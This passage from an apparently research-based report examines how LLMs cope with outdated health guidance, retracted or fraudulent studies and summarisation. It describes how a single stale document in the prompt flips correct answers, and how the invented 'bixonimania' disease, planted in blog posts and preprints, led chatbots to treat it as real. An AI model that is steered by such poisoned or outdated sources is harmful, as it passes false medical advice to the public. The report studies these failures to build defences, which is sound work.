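About 31% of the questions came from documents that the agency had at least partly updated in 2024, after many of the models' training cut-offs. The benchmark doesn't show whether the models knew about the updates, because a document counts as updated even if the passage behind the question stayed the same, and the benchmark doesn't score changed advice separately.

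Scores dropped when the models had to write their own answers to 760 of the questions. GPT-4.5 fell from 93% to 59%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 74%. For example, o1 recommended four weeks of extra surveillance after a scabies outbreak in a care home, when the guidance recommends 12. It also advised stopping the flu drug zanamivir if doctors suspected resistance, when the guidance tells them to continue it and arrange urgent testing. The test can't show whether these answers were outdated or made up. The models did better on guidance for the public, where o1 scored 86%.

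In July 2026 the agency's researchers published a follow-up, *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026), that added RAG. It gave 11 models passages from the same guidance to use in their answers. The best search method combined keywords with similarity in meaning. It ranked the right passage first for 80% of questions and in the top ten for 99%. The table compares multiple-choice scores in the two studies.

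| Model | From memory | With retrieved guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (also wrote the questions) | 87.4% | 99.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.1% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.6% | 66.4% |

All but the smallest model in the table did better with retrieved guidance than GPT-4.5 did from memory. This is good news for agencies that want to run a model on their own computers. But the right passages were probably easier to find than they would be for real questions, because an LLM had written each question from the passage that contained the answer. A worried parent would use different words and might ask about something the guidance doesn't cover.

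The gains were less clear when the models wrote their own answers. Most medium and large models included the key points in roughly 90% of answers or more. But even the best model kept to the guidance in only 64% of its answers, and the others often added advice that the relevant passage did not contain. The 36% that failed were not necessarily all wrong, because the LLM grader compared each answer with a single passage and so also failed answers that added correct advice from elsewhere in the guidance. Extra advice can still be harmful if it applies to a different group of people.

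Nobody knows how many of the answers contained factual errors, because the grades for factual consistency were unreliable. Feldman and colleagues had two people grade 100 answers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On factual consistency, the two people's agreement was 0.46, and the LLM's grades agreed with theirs at only 0.06 and 0.17. Grades for following the guidance were much more reliable, with agreement of 0.64 and 0.71.

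The models' task was also easier than a chatbot's would be in an outbreak, because they searched a collection of current guidance. On the open web, old versions of guidance often stay online for years after they are replaced.

### Old documents in the search results

Searching by meaning works poorly when two versions of a document are almost identical. The software turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are about equally close to a question about the time limit, so the search can't determine which one applies.

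*VersionRAG* (2025) describes the same problem in software manuals, where a question about one version retrieved passages from three. Its system maps how each document has changed and searches only the relevant version. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, this raised accuracy from 58% to 90% on a set of questions about documents with several versions.

An outdated document can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would have answered correctly without the document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 changes to official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They took questions that a model answered correctly from memory and asked them again with one outdated document in the prompt. With no instruction to trust the document, a small Llama model changed its correct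 answer 30% of the time and a small Qwen model 37%. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

Outdated documents can mislead stronger models too. In a stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right on its own. This matters to agencies because they have good reason to tell a chatbot to answer only from the documents it receives. That instruction helps prevent invented advice, but it also makes an outdated document more dangerous.

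In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The models should have followed the document before the revision and rejected it afterwards, but the date made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the large Llama model in at least 47. A label such as "Replaced on 31 August 2026" is therefore probably much more useful than "Published on 28 May 2026".

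An agency can add these labels to its own documents, but not to news stories or other websites that repeat their content. Another option is to rank newer documents higher before the model sees them. In tests with one current and two outdated documents, this reduced by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that models abandoned. It works only if the dates are right, and a reposted web page may have a new date on old advice.

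More searching doesn't always make a model more accurate. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 alone was 79.7% accurate on current guidelines. Its accuracy was higher (85.3%) with ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, but lower (76.6%) with Biomni, a biomedical research agent. On older guidelines, both improved accuracy, and ToolUniverse raised it from 37.7% to 51.9%.

In one failed case, the tools found the right guideline, and the researchers blame the failure on conflicting information from other sources. But one of the searches returned only the guideline's abstract, which doesn't include the follow-up schedule needed to answer the question. A system can therefore find the right document without giving the model the relevant passage.

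*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence that conflicting sources cause errors. The researchers gave five small and mid-sized models research abstracts from different years and compared the answers with official Australian information on medicines. They report that contradictory abstracts reduced word overlap with the official answers by 18.2% on average, but their scores for the five models give a drop of about 12%. Even the least contradictory abstracts reduced overlap by about 9% compared with the abstracts most similar to the question, so most of the drop probably came from using less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a correct answer can use different words.

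### Noticing a change and applying all of it

The ChronoEvo benchmark, published in October 2026, gives the model the relevant passage from the new guideline, so the model doesn't have to search for it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues built it from the TempoMed team's collection of guideline histories (*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, 2026). GPT-5 compared old and new versions, listed the changes that mattered for patients, and then checked each one in a separate step, which left 1,709 revisions from 308 guideline updates.

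| Kind of revision | Number |
|---|---|
| New recommendation added | 541 |
| Change to diagnosis | 177 |
| Change to a procedure | 164 |
| Change of dose or schedule | 152 |
| Change of strength or certainty | 149 |
| Change of threshold | 116 |
| Wider group of patients | 104 |
| Change to monitoring | 76 |
| Recommendation removed | 75 |
| Recommendation replaced by another | 73 |
| Narrower group of patients | 65 |
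| Other | 17 |

The benchmark has three evidence conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the topic and must give the current recommendation from memory. In the prior-only condition, it also receives the old recommendation and its year. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the old recommendation and the supporting passage from the new guideline, and must write an updated recommendation. The results below are all from the full-evidence condition, where the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

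GPT-5 graded each answer in three ways. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the main direction of the change. It was clinically correct if it agreed with the current recommendation. It fully incorporated the revision only if it included every clinically important part, such as who should get the treatment, the dose and how strongly the guideline recommends it.

A change in the treatment of rectal cancer, which Guan and colleagues give as an example of a guideline revision, shows the difference. After chemotherapy or radiotherapy, some patients have no detectable tumour left, and doctors can monitor them instead of operating. This is called watch-and-wait. In 2021, a Spanish guideline did not formally recommend it and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version recommends presenting it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete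 response, meaning that doctors can no longer find any tumour. A model might update the advice in these ways:

| Invented answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Present watch-and-wait as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response." | Correct update |
| "Present watch-and-wait as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, but only in a clinical trial." | Blended: the limit to trials comes from 2021 |
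| "Present watch-and-wait as an option to patients who have finished chemotherapy or radiotherapy." | Omitted condition: the complete response is missing |

All three answers reflect the move towards offering watch-and-wait, so a grader would probably count them as recognising the revision. The last is the most dangerous because it might lead patients who still have a tumour to decide against surgery. Its error is also hard to spot because the whole answer sounds like the new guideline.

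All 14 models in the study recognised revisions much more often than they fully incorporated them. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
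| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Larger models usually gave better answers, but within each model family the gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it stayed about the same. MedGemma, Google's medical model, did worse than the general-purpose Phi-4, so medical training did not guarantee better answers.

Two physicians graded a sample of 300 answers and judged 144 to be incomplete. Of those, 61 were clinically incorrect, and the other 83 were still consistent with the new guideline. For the public, clinical correctness probably matters more than completeness. About one in 12 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers was clinically incorrect, even when the prompt included the new guideline's text.

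Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in most detail. About 41.5% of its answers were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept outdated advice and 4.5% blended old and new, so most of its failures were missing or wrong details. When the researchers prompted the model to favour the new evidence over the old recommendation, outdated advice fell to 4.3%, blends fell to 2.7% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could easily be chance.

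This makes sense if most of the problem is omission, because telling a model to prefer the new text doesn't tell it to include every condition. The original prompt may also have encouraged omissions by asking for a concise answer of at most about 200 words. The model was less likely to fully incorporate a long recommendation than a short one. A useful next test would ask the model to list every condition in the new text before writing its answer. Public health messages also have to be short, so fitting in every condition would still be difficult in practice.

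Replacements were the hardest kind of change for Qwen3-4B. It recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1% (30 of 73), compared with 72.0% of removed recommendations. That difference remained significant after statistical correction, although the variation across all 12 kinds of change could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

Models gave outdated advice most often when the new guideline changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7% of answers) or widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%), compared with 3.0% when it added something new. Agencies often make both kinds of change in an outbreak, extending a vaccine to more people or recommending it more firmly as results come in.

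Because GPT-5 extracted the revisions, checked them and graded the answers, it could have made the same mistake at every stage. The physicians' grades offer some reassurance, since they matched GPT-5's 85% of the time on whether an answer fully incorporated a revision. The physicians were slightly stricter, passing 52% of the sample compared with GPT-5's 57%. A second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, found almost the same gap for Qwen3-4B. But the physicians saw only 300 cases, so some of the 1,709 reference answers could still be wrong.

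### From clinical guidelines to outbreak advice

Years usually pass between versions of a clinical guideline, but WHO replaced its first Ervebo guidance after 95 days. Models will probably do worse from memory in an outbreak than they did on TempoMed, because new advice will have had little time to enter their training data. Searching for current advice may also be harder in the first days after a change, when most news stories and web pages still repeat the old advice. It is less clear whether models would leave out more conditions, because outbreak guidance can be short and explicit, which would help, but often contains exceptions like the one for Ervebo.

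Benchmarks can go out of date as well. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on recent cancer guidelines. Its score on current questions about lung cancer rose from 44.8% to 58.4%, but its score on the lung cancer questions in an older benchmark fell from 32.7% to 23.2% because most of the answer key was outdated. An answer key for outbreak advice could go out of date within weeks, so each answer needs a start date and an end date.

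People also use newer models than these studies tested. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the small open-weight models, and its successors may do better still. But an agency that runs a small model on its own computers to save money or protect data can't assume that its model has improved as much.

An agency could test its chatbot whenever it replaces guidance. Staff would write one question for each change and one for each condition, then ask the chatbot with both the old and new versions in its collection. For the August guidance on Ervebo, they might ask whether a health worker can get the vaccine outside a trial, whether contacts of patients can join one, and what records a clinic needs for exceptional use. If the chatbot gets any of these wrong, staff can check which passages it received and fix the search, the labels or the prompt before the public relies on it.

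## Studies of retracted, flawed and invented sources

Some sources, unlike outdated guidance, were wrong when they were published, because of invented data, poor methods or honest mistakes. An accurate summary of such a source repeats the error, so a reviewer can't catch it by checking the summary against the source.

False data in a source is harder to detect than a fact invented by an LLM. If an LLM writes that a drug halved deaths and the paper doesn't report this, anyone who opens the paper can see the mistake. If the paper does report it but is based on invented patients, only someone who examines the data will find out. Human reviewers accepted false data several times during the COVID-19 pandemic. LLMs tested since then recognise fewer than one in five retracted papers from memory, and web search solves the problem only if the tool also checks for retractions.

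### Surgisphere and the paused trials

Surgisphere was a US company that claimed to hold the electronic health records of COVID-19 patients in hospitals around the world. Its data appeared in an April 2020 preprint on ivermectin, a drug against parasites. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* (O'Mathúna, 2022) reports that the preprint put the death rate at 0.7% with ivermectin and 18.6% without it. A second version, which compared similar patients, put the rates at 1.4% and 8.5%.

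Carlos Chaccour, a Venezuelan physician who had studied ivermectin, noticed details in the data that could not be true. For example, the data included three patients on ventilators in African hospitals when doctors had identified only two COVID-19 patients in Africa, neither on a ventilator.

Latin American governments cited the preprint when they recommended ivermectin, as Offord reported in *Surgisphere Sows Confusion About Another Unproven COVID-19 Drug*. Peru added the drug to its treatment guidelines on 8 May 2020 and removed it in October. The preprint was only part of the reason. ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona, also lists laboratory results and local experience with the drug as factors. Peru's health minister said there was no time to wait for scientific evidence. According to Boston University, Brazil, Honduras, Panama and Peru all distributed ivermectin in 2020 before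 anyone had completed a randomised trial.

Surgisphere's data had a faster effect on research into hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, in which those who took hydroxychloroquine or a related drug were more likely to die. The following day, WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial, which was recruiting patients at more than 400 hospitals in 35 countries. France, Italy and Australia stopped enrolling patients in trials of the drug, withdrew permission to use it outside trials, or did both (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020, *COVID-19 therapeutics*).

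In the UK's RECOVERY trial, by contrast, the independent monitoring committee responded to the drug regulator's concerns by examining safety data from the trial's own patients. By 24 May it had found no reason to stop recruiting. The committee didn't need to know that Surgisphere's data was unreliable, because it had better data.

On 28 May, 120 researchers signed a letter to *The Lancet* questioning the paper's data. Surgisphere refused to let anyone check the data independently, and Australian hospitals told journalists they had never heard of the company. Three of the paper's authors retracted it in early June, about two weeks after publication.

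The retraction did not mean that hydroxychloroquine worked. On 5 June, RECOVERY's investigators announced that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, and WHO ended its own trial of it on 17 June. An automated system would have been right to delete the claim that hydroxychloroquine increases deaths, but not to replace it with a claim that the drug is safe or effective.

### How one preprint changed the ivermectin estimates

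In November 2020, Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19 by more than 90%. The study was one of the largest randomised trials of the drug at the time, and many reviewers included it in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate.

A hypothetical example shows how much a single false trial can matter. The drug makes no difference in trials A, B and C, and the researchers in trial D made up their data.

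| Trial | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Risk ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| B | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| C | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| D | 4 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.10 | 3.77 |

The risk ratio is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it, so anything below 1 favours the drug. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of the logarithm of its risk ratio, which gives more weight to trials with more deaths. The pooled result is the weighted average of the logarithms:

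ln(pooled risk ratio) = (6.25 × ln 1 + 3.77 × ln 0.10) ÷ (6.25 + 3.77) = −0.87

With trial D included, the risk ratio is 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.78), or 58% fewer deaths. Without it, the risk ratio is 1.00 (0.46 to 2.19), so the entire effect comes from a trial with 38% of the weight. An LLM that included trial D would report that the drug saves lives, even if it copied every number correctly and made no arithmetic errors.

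Something similar happened to Andrew Hill, a researcher at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues. The table shows three versions of their estimate. The first is from NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022), a blog post by Paul Sax, who edited the journal that published their meta-analysis. The second is from i-Base, a British HIV information service, and the third is from the revised text of Hill, Garratt and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021).

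| Version | Risk ratio for death | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Presented in early 2021 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Published on 6 July 2021, with Elgazzar | 0.44 | 56% |
| Revised, without Elgazzar | 0.90 | 10%, not statistically significant |

The preprint server withdrew the Elgazzar study on 14 July, eight days after Hill and colleagues published their meta-analysis. In August, the journal announced that the team would retract the meta-analysis and submit a new version, as Retraction Watch reported in *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021).

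Elgazzar's fraudulent data explains only part of the change from 0.44 to 0.90. Hill and colleagues also removed a Lebanese trial that seemed to contain duplicated patients, and they left eight trials with a high risk of bias out of the main analysis. They must have added some trials too, because the total number of patients rose from 3,328 to 3,349. So the comparison shows what happened when the researchers checked their sources more strictly.

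A bad trial affects a pooled result more when there are few others. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues had only four trials to pool for *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (2022). They rated one as potentially fraudulent and two as having a high risk of bias, and had some concerns about the fourth.

Much better evidence is now available. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 40 trials, found no significant effect of ivermectin on deaths among hospital patients (risk ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.20) or outpatients (0.88, 0.55 to 1.42). People still promote ivermectin for viral diseases, including hantavirus.

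### Why reviewers missed the false data

The reviewers had made some checks. Hill had contacted the researchers behind the largest trial in his analysis, who repeatedly assured him that their data was sound. A researcher on another review had also written to Elgazzar's team and found no reason for doubt. Reviewers normally use a checklist to judge the risk of bias, with questions such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. These checklists are good at finding weak designs, but they are largely based on the assumption that the trial took place as described.

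Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, noticed that parts of the preprint's introduction appeared to come from other sources. He contacted specialists in scientific fraud, who compared the preprint with its raw data. The preprint described all the patients as adults, but the data included some under 18. Some of the data dated from before the study had supposedly begun, and the records of about 79 participants were nearly identical to those of others. The lead author defended the study and said he could explain the apparent problems.

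According to *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*, Lawrence and his colleagues argued that this showed the danger of basing meta-analyses on published summary figures. The alternative is to obtain the data on each patient. Software can find duplicated rows in a spreadsheet within seconds, so AI could make such checks routine if researchers shared their data. An LLM that extracts numbers from PDFs cannot find the duplicates, because it receives only the totals.

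Stricter rules about which trials to include can also limit the damage. O'Mathúna examined an enthusiastic review of ivermectin by Kory and colleagues, which counted the Elgazzar trial of hospital patients twice. The review also included trials in which patients took ivermectin with other drugs, so nobody could tell which drug had helped. Cochrane's reviewers excluded such trials and concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether ivermectin affected deaths.

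Two other reviews from spring 2021 show why summarising conclusions without the numbers can mislead. One found that ivermectin reduced deaths by 62% and rated the evidence as moderately certain. The other concluded that ivermectin did not reduce deaths, although its risk ratio of 0.37 meant 63% fewer deaths. Its confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.13, so the result could have been due to chance. An LLM could quote both conclusions accurately and still give the false impression that the reviews had found very different effects.

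### What models remember about retractions

An LLM might have learned about a famous retraction from its training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this with three open-weight models without internet access. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had all received a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training cut-offs, so the models should be more likely to recognise these retractions than most others.

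| Model | Retracted papers recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models tended to recognise the same papers. All three identified the same 14 retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and all three missed the same 125. An agency that ran all three and investigated every paper flagged by any of them would miss 78% of the retractions.

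When the models correctly identified a retraction, they often got the reasons wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper to fabricated data, while the journal's notice cited concerns about the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials. When the models answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. They seem to have searched the supplied text instead of drawing on their training.

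Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted. Given only titles and abstracts, the models made 28 false claims of retraction and gave 48,803 correct answers. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims, but in nearly half the cases they gave no answer or used a format that Thelwall's software could not read. Some of the false claims came with long, invented retraction notices. One notice described plagiarism and mathematical errors in a paper and named a journal that had never published that paper.

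Retractions are so rare that even with a false alarm rate of 0.06%, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings, as they do in outbreak surveillance. If journals had retracted 20 of 10,000 papers, a model with this false alarm rate that finds 18% of retracted papers would correctly flag about four papers and wrongly flag about six.

Asking models to find the errors doesn't work either. When Thelwall asked whether papers contained "clear errors" in their methods, all three models answered yes for most of them. Gemma did so for at least 97% of the papers in every journal, which is too many for its warnings to help readers choose which papers to trust. Thelwall checked a sample and found that some of the supposed errors were trivial and others did not exist.

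The most encouraging result came from three retracted papers that the comparison set accidentally included, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that models can use a retraction label if the text they receive includes one.

### Whether searching online solves the problem

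Thelwall did not test chatbots that can search the web, which could in principle look up each paper. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* tested four AI research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data to its search engine and cited only five of the papers in a repeat test.

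The test was small, and the products have probably changed since then. But the Consensus result makes sense. Ordinary search selects papers by their relevance to a question, and a retracted paper can be highly relevant, so the tool has to check for retractions separately. Even with that check, Consensus cited about a quarter of the retracted papers.

The model also has to use the retraction notice correctly. Models often apply only part of a revised guideline, and they could make a similar mistake with a retraction, for example by mentioning it in one sentence and relying on the paper's results in the next.

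### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease to test whether AI would treat it as real. They described the disease, "bixonimania", in two blog posts and two preprints. It supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker first reported the results in *Nature*, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises them.

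The team left obvious clues in the preprints. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that the main author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that his university does not exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

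In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT discussed whether users' symptoms matched it. Futurism reported that Perplexity also treated the disease as real. Some questions named bixonimania, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström said that the chatbots she tried suggested it only after ruling out more common causes such as allergies.

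She designed the experiment to show students how false information gets into training data, but the dates suggest that web search mattered at least as much as training data. The server posted one of the preprints, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), on 6 May, so the April answers must have come from the blog posts or the other preprint. Companies usually need months to train and release a model, so chatbots that described the disease within weeks probably drew on web search, which would mean that searching made their answers worse.

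The published accounts don't show how often the chatbots made this mistake, because they give examples rather than results from a fixed set of questions. The chatbots were also easy to fool about bixonimania, because the name was invented and the only pages about it were fake. For a real disease, a search would find many reliable pages that could outweigh a fake one. In its first days, a new outbreak is similar to bixonimania because there may be only a few pages about it.

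The hoax also fooled three dermatologists in India, who cited one of the fake preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. This gave chatbots a more respectable source for the same false claim. The editor retracted the paper on 30 March 2026 because it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a "fictitious disease". The notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), records that the authors disagreed with the decision.

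Chatbots still gave inconsistent answers in 2026. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later.

### Invented references

LLMs can also write references to papers that don't exist, often with real researchers' names and plausible titles. The best-known official example is the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, which the US government published in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the report's cited studies did not appear to exist. Some links contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to citations, which suggests that someone used ChatGPT to prepare the references. The White House blamed formatting problems, and officials replaced the missing studies.

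Looking up each title or identifier easily catches invented references, but it would not have caught the reference to bixonimania, because the fake preprint was online. The table shows why an agency needs more than one check.

| Problem | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is there a retraction notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | No | – | – |
| Real paper, invented finding | Yes | No | No |
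| Retracted paper, copied accurately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flawed paper that nobody has retracted | Yes | Yes | No |

The flawed paper in the last row passes all three checks. Someone has to examine its methods and data, as Lawrence did with Elgazzar's.

### What retraction checks and preprint labels can catch

Most journal papers and preprints have a permanent identifier called a DOI. Software can compare the DOIs in a summary with a database of retractions, such as the one Retraction Watch compiles. Crossref, a non-profit organisation that registers DOIs, has made that database freely available since 2023. An agency can repeat the check every day for everything it has published, at almost no cost.

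In *Correction*, Cruciani admitted that in August 2021 his team had submitted a review that included the Elgazzar trial, without knowing that the preprint server had withdrawn the trial on 14 July. An automatic check for withdrawn sources on the day of submission could have warned them, if its database covered preprints.

But a check finds nothing until someone issues a notice. The next table shows how long four false or flawed sources remained in circulation. The dates for the mask study, in which the researchers had misjudged the limits of their test for the virus, come from *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*

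| Source | Published or posted | Retracted or withdrawn | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere study in *The Lancet* | 22 May 2020 | Early June 2020 | 2 weeks |
| Study of masks and COVID-19 | 6 April 2020 | 2 June 2020 | 8 weeks |
| Elgazzar preprint on ivermectin | November 2020 | 14 July 2021 | 8 months |
| Bixonimania preprint | 6 May 2024 | 10 April 2026 | 23 months |

Even the shortest of these delays was long enough for WHO to pause part of a global trial. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, confirmed cases in the DRC tripled in eight days, so a false finding could affect many patients before it is retracted.

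Some warnings also fall short of a retraction. Journals can publish an expression of concern when editors have doubts about a paper but have not reached a decision. The review by Kory and colleagues received one in 2022 because of allegations about data in one of its sources, as Retraction Watch reported in *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022). Software that records only retractions would treat the review as sound. Authors can also remove a preprint without fully explaining why. Some co-authors took down Surgisphere's ivermectin preprint, saying it was not ready for peer review, but did not indicate that the data might be false.

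Labelling preprints helps in a different way, by warning readers that no journal has reviewed the work. But the bixonimania preprint carried such a label, and people still cited it. Such labels also do not help readers spot papers that passed peer review but were still wrong, including the *Lancet* study and the *Cureus* paper. Excluding preprints would be a mistake in an emergency. WHO's advisers needed preprints and unpublished data to decide whether to test Ervebo against Bundibugyo, and waiting for journals would have delayed the decision by months.

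### Linking public claims to their sources

When a journal retracts a paper, an agency has to find every leaflet, web page and chatbot answer that relies on it. This is much easier if staff keep a record of each public claim and its sources. The record should also include the studies those sources rely on, because a leaflet is more likely to cite a meta-analysis than the trials in it.

The ivermectin case shows how recording the trials in a meta-analysis could give an agency earlier warning of problems. Suppose a leaflet published on 10 July 2021 had stated that ivermectin cut COVID-19 deaths by 56%, citing the meta-analysis by Hill and colleagues. If the agency had recorded only the meta-analysis, its first warning would have been the journal's expression of concern on 9 August. If it had also recorded the trials, the withdrawal of one of them, Elgazzar, on 14 July would have flagged the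 leaflet 26 days sooner.

The record also needs a dated copy of each source. The PubMed entry for *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* has kept its DOI and now carries a retraction label, but its abstract contains the revised risk ratio of 0.90. Someone who followed the leaflet's link today would not find the 56% figure and might conclude that the agency or its AI had invented it.

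LOVS, the Ebola tracking tool, already links its claims to documents, and an LLM could help build similar records by matching sentences in a leaflet to passages in its sources. There seems to be no published test of how well this works in a health agency. An agency could run a simple test by marking a source as retracted in a drill, then measuring how long staff take to find every message that depends on it and how many they miss.

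Once the affected claims have been found, someone has to redo the analysis without the bad study. After the Elgazzar study was withdrawn, Kory and colleagues announced that removing it had made little difference to their results. O'Mathúna found that they had also added three new studies without saying so. In one of them, 398 of 617 people who took ivermectin became infected, compared with 433 of 619 in the control group, a difference that was not significant. Kory and colleagues instead used the number who developed symptoms, 32 compared with 64, even though their analysis was supposed to count infections.

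## Experiments on AI summaries and AI-written health messages

A summary can mislead even when every study behind it is accurate. It may leave out who took part, present a correlation as a cause, or turn one past result into a general rule. LLMs often broaden findings in this way. In several experiments, readers rated AI-written health messages at least as highly as human-written ones. It is much less clear whether these messages change what people do.

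### From a sound study to a misleading message

In this invented example, researchers study intravenous fluids, given through a drip, in patients with Bundibugyo.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Abstract | "Among 212 adults admitted to two treatment centres in June, starting intravenous fluids within six hours was associated with lower mortality (31% vs 44%)." |
| AI summary | "Early intravenous fluids reduce deaths from Bundibugyo virus disease." |
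| Public message | "Ebola symptoms? A drip can save your life." |

The summary leaves out the study population, so a finding about adults in two treatment centres now seems to cover children and patients everywhere. It also replaces "was associated with" with "reduce", even though nurses may have started drips soonest in patients who were calm and awake, and those patients may have been more likely to survive anyway. The present tense makes a result from June sound like a general rule.

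The public message then turns the finding into advice. Someone who follows it might pay for a drip at home instead of going to a treatment centre, putting their family and whoever inserts the needle at risk.

A safer message would be: "Go to a treatment centre as soon as you have symptoms. Adults who got a drip soon after arriving were more likely to survive, but we don't yet know whether the drip was the reason." The instruction can be firm because it doesn't depend on the uncertain finding.

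### How often models broaden findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original texts and counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- made a claim about a whole category without saying how many ("statins reduce heart attacks")
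- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action.

In one case, the original study found that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, improved blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them but left out the doses and the 26-week period.

The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, based on 100 medical abstracts. The prompt for the last column included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

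| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse and roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but did not test that explanation.

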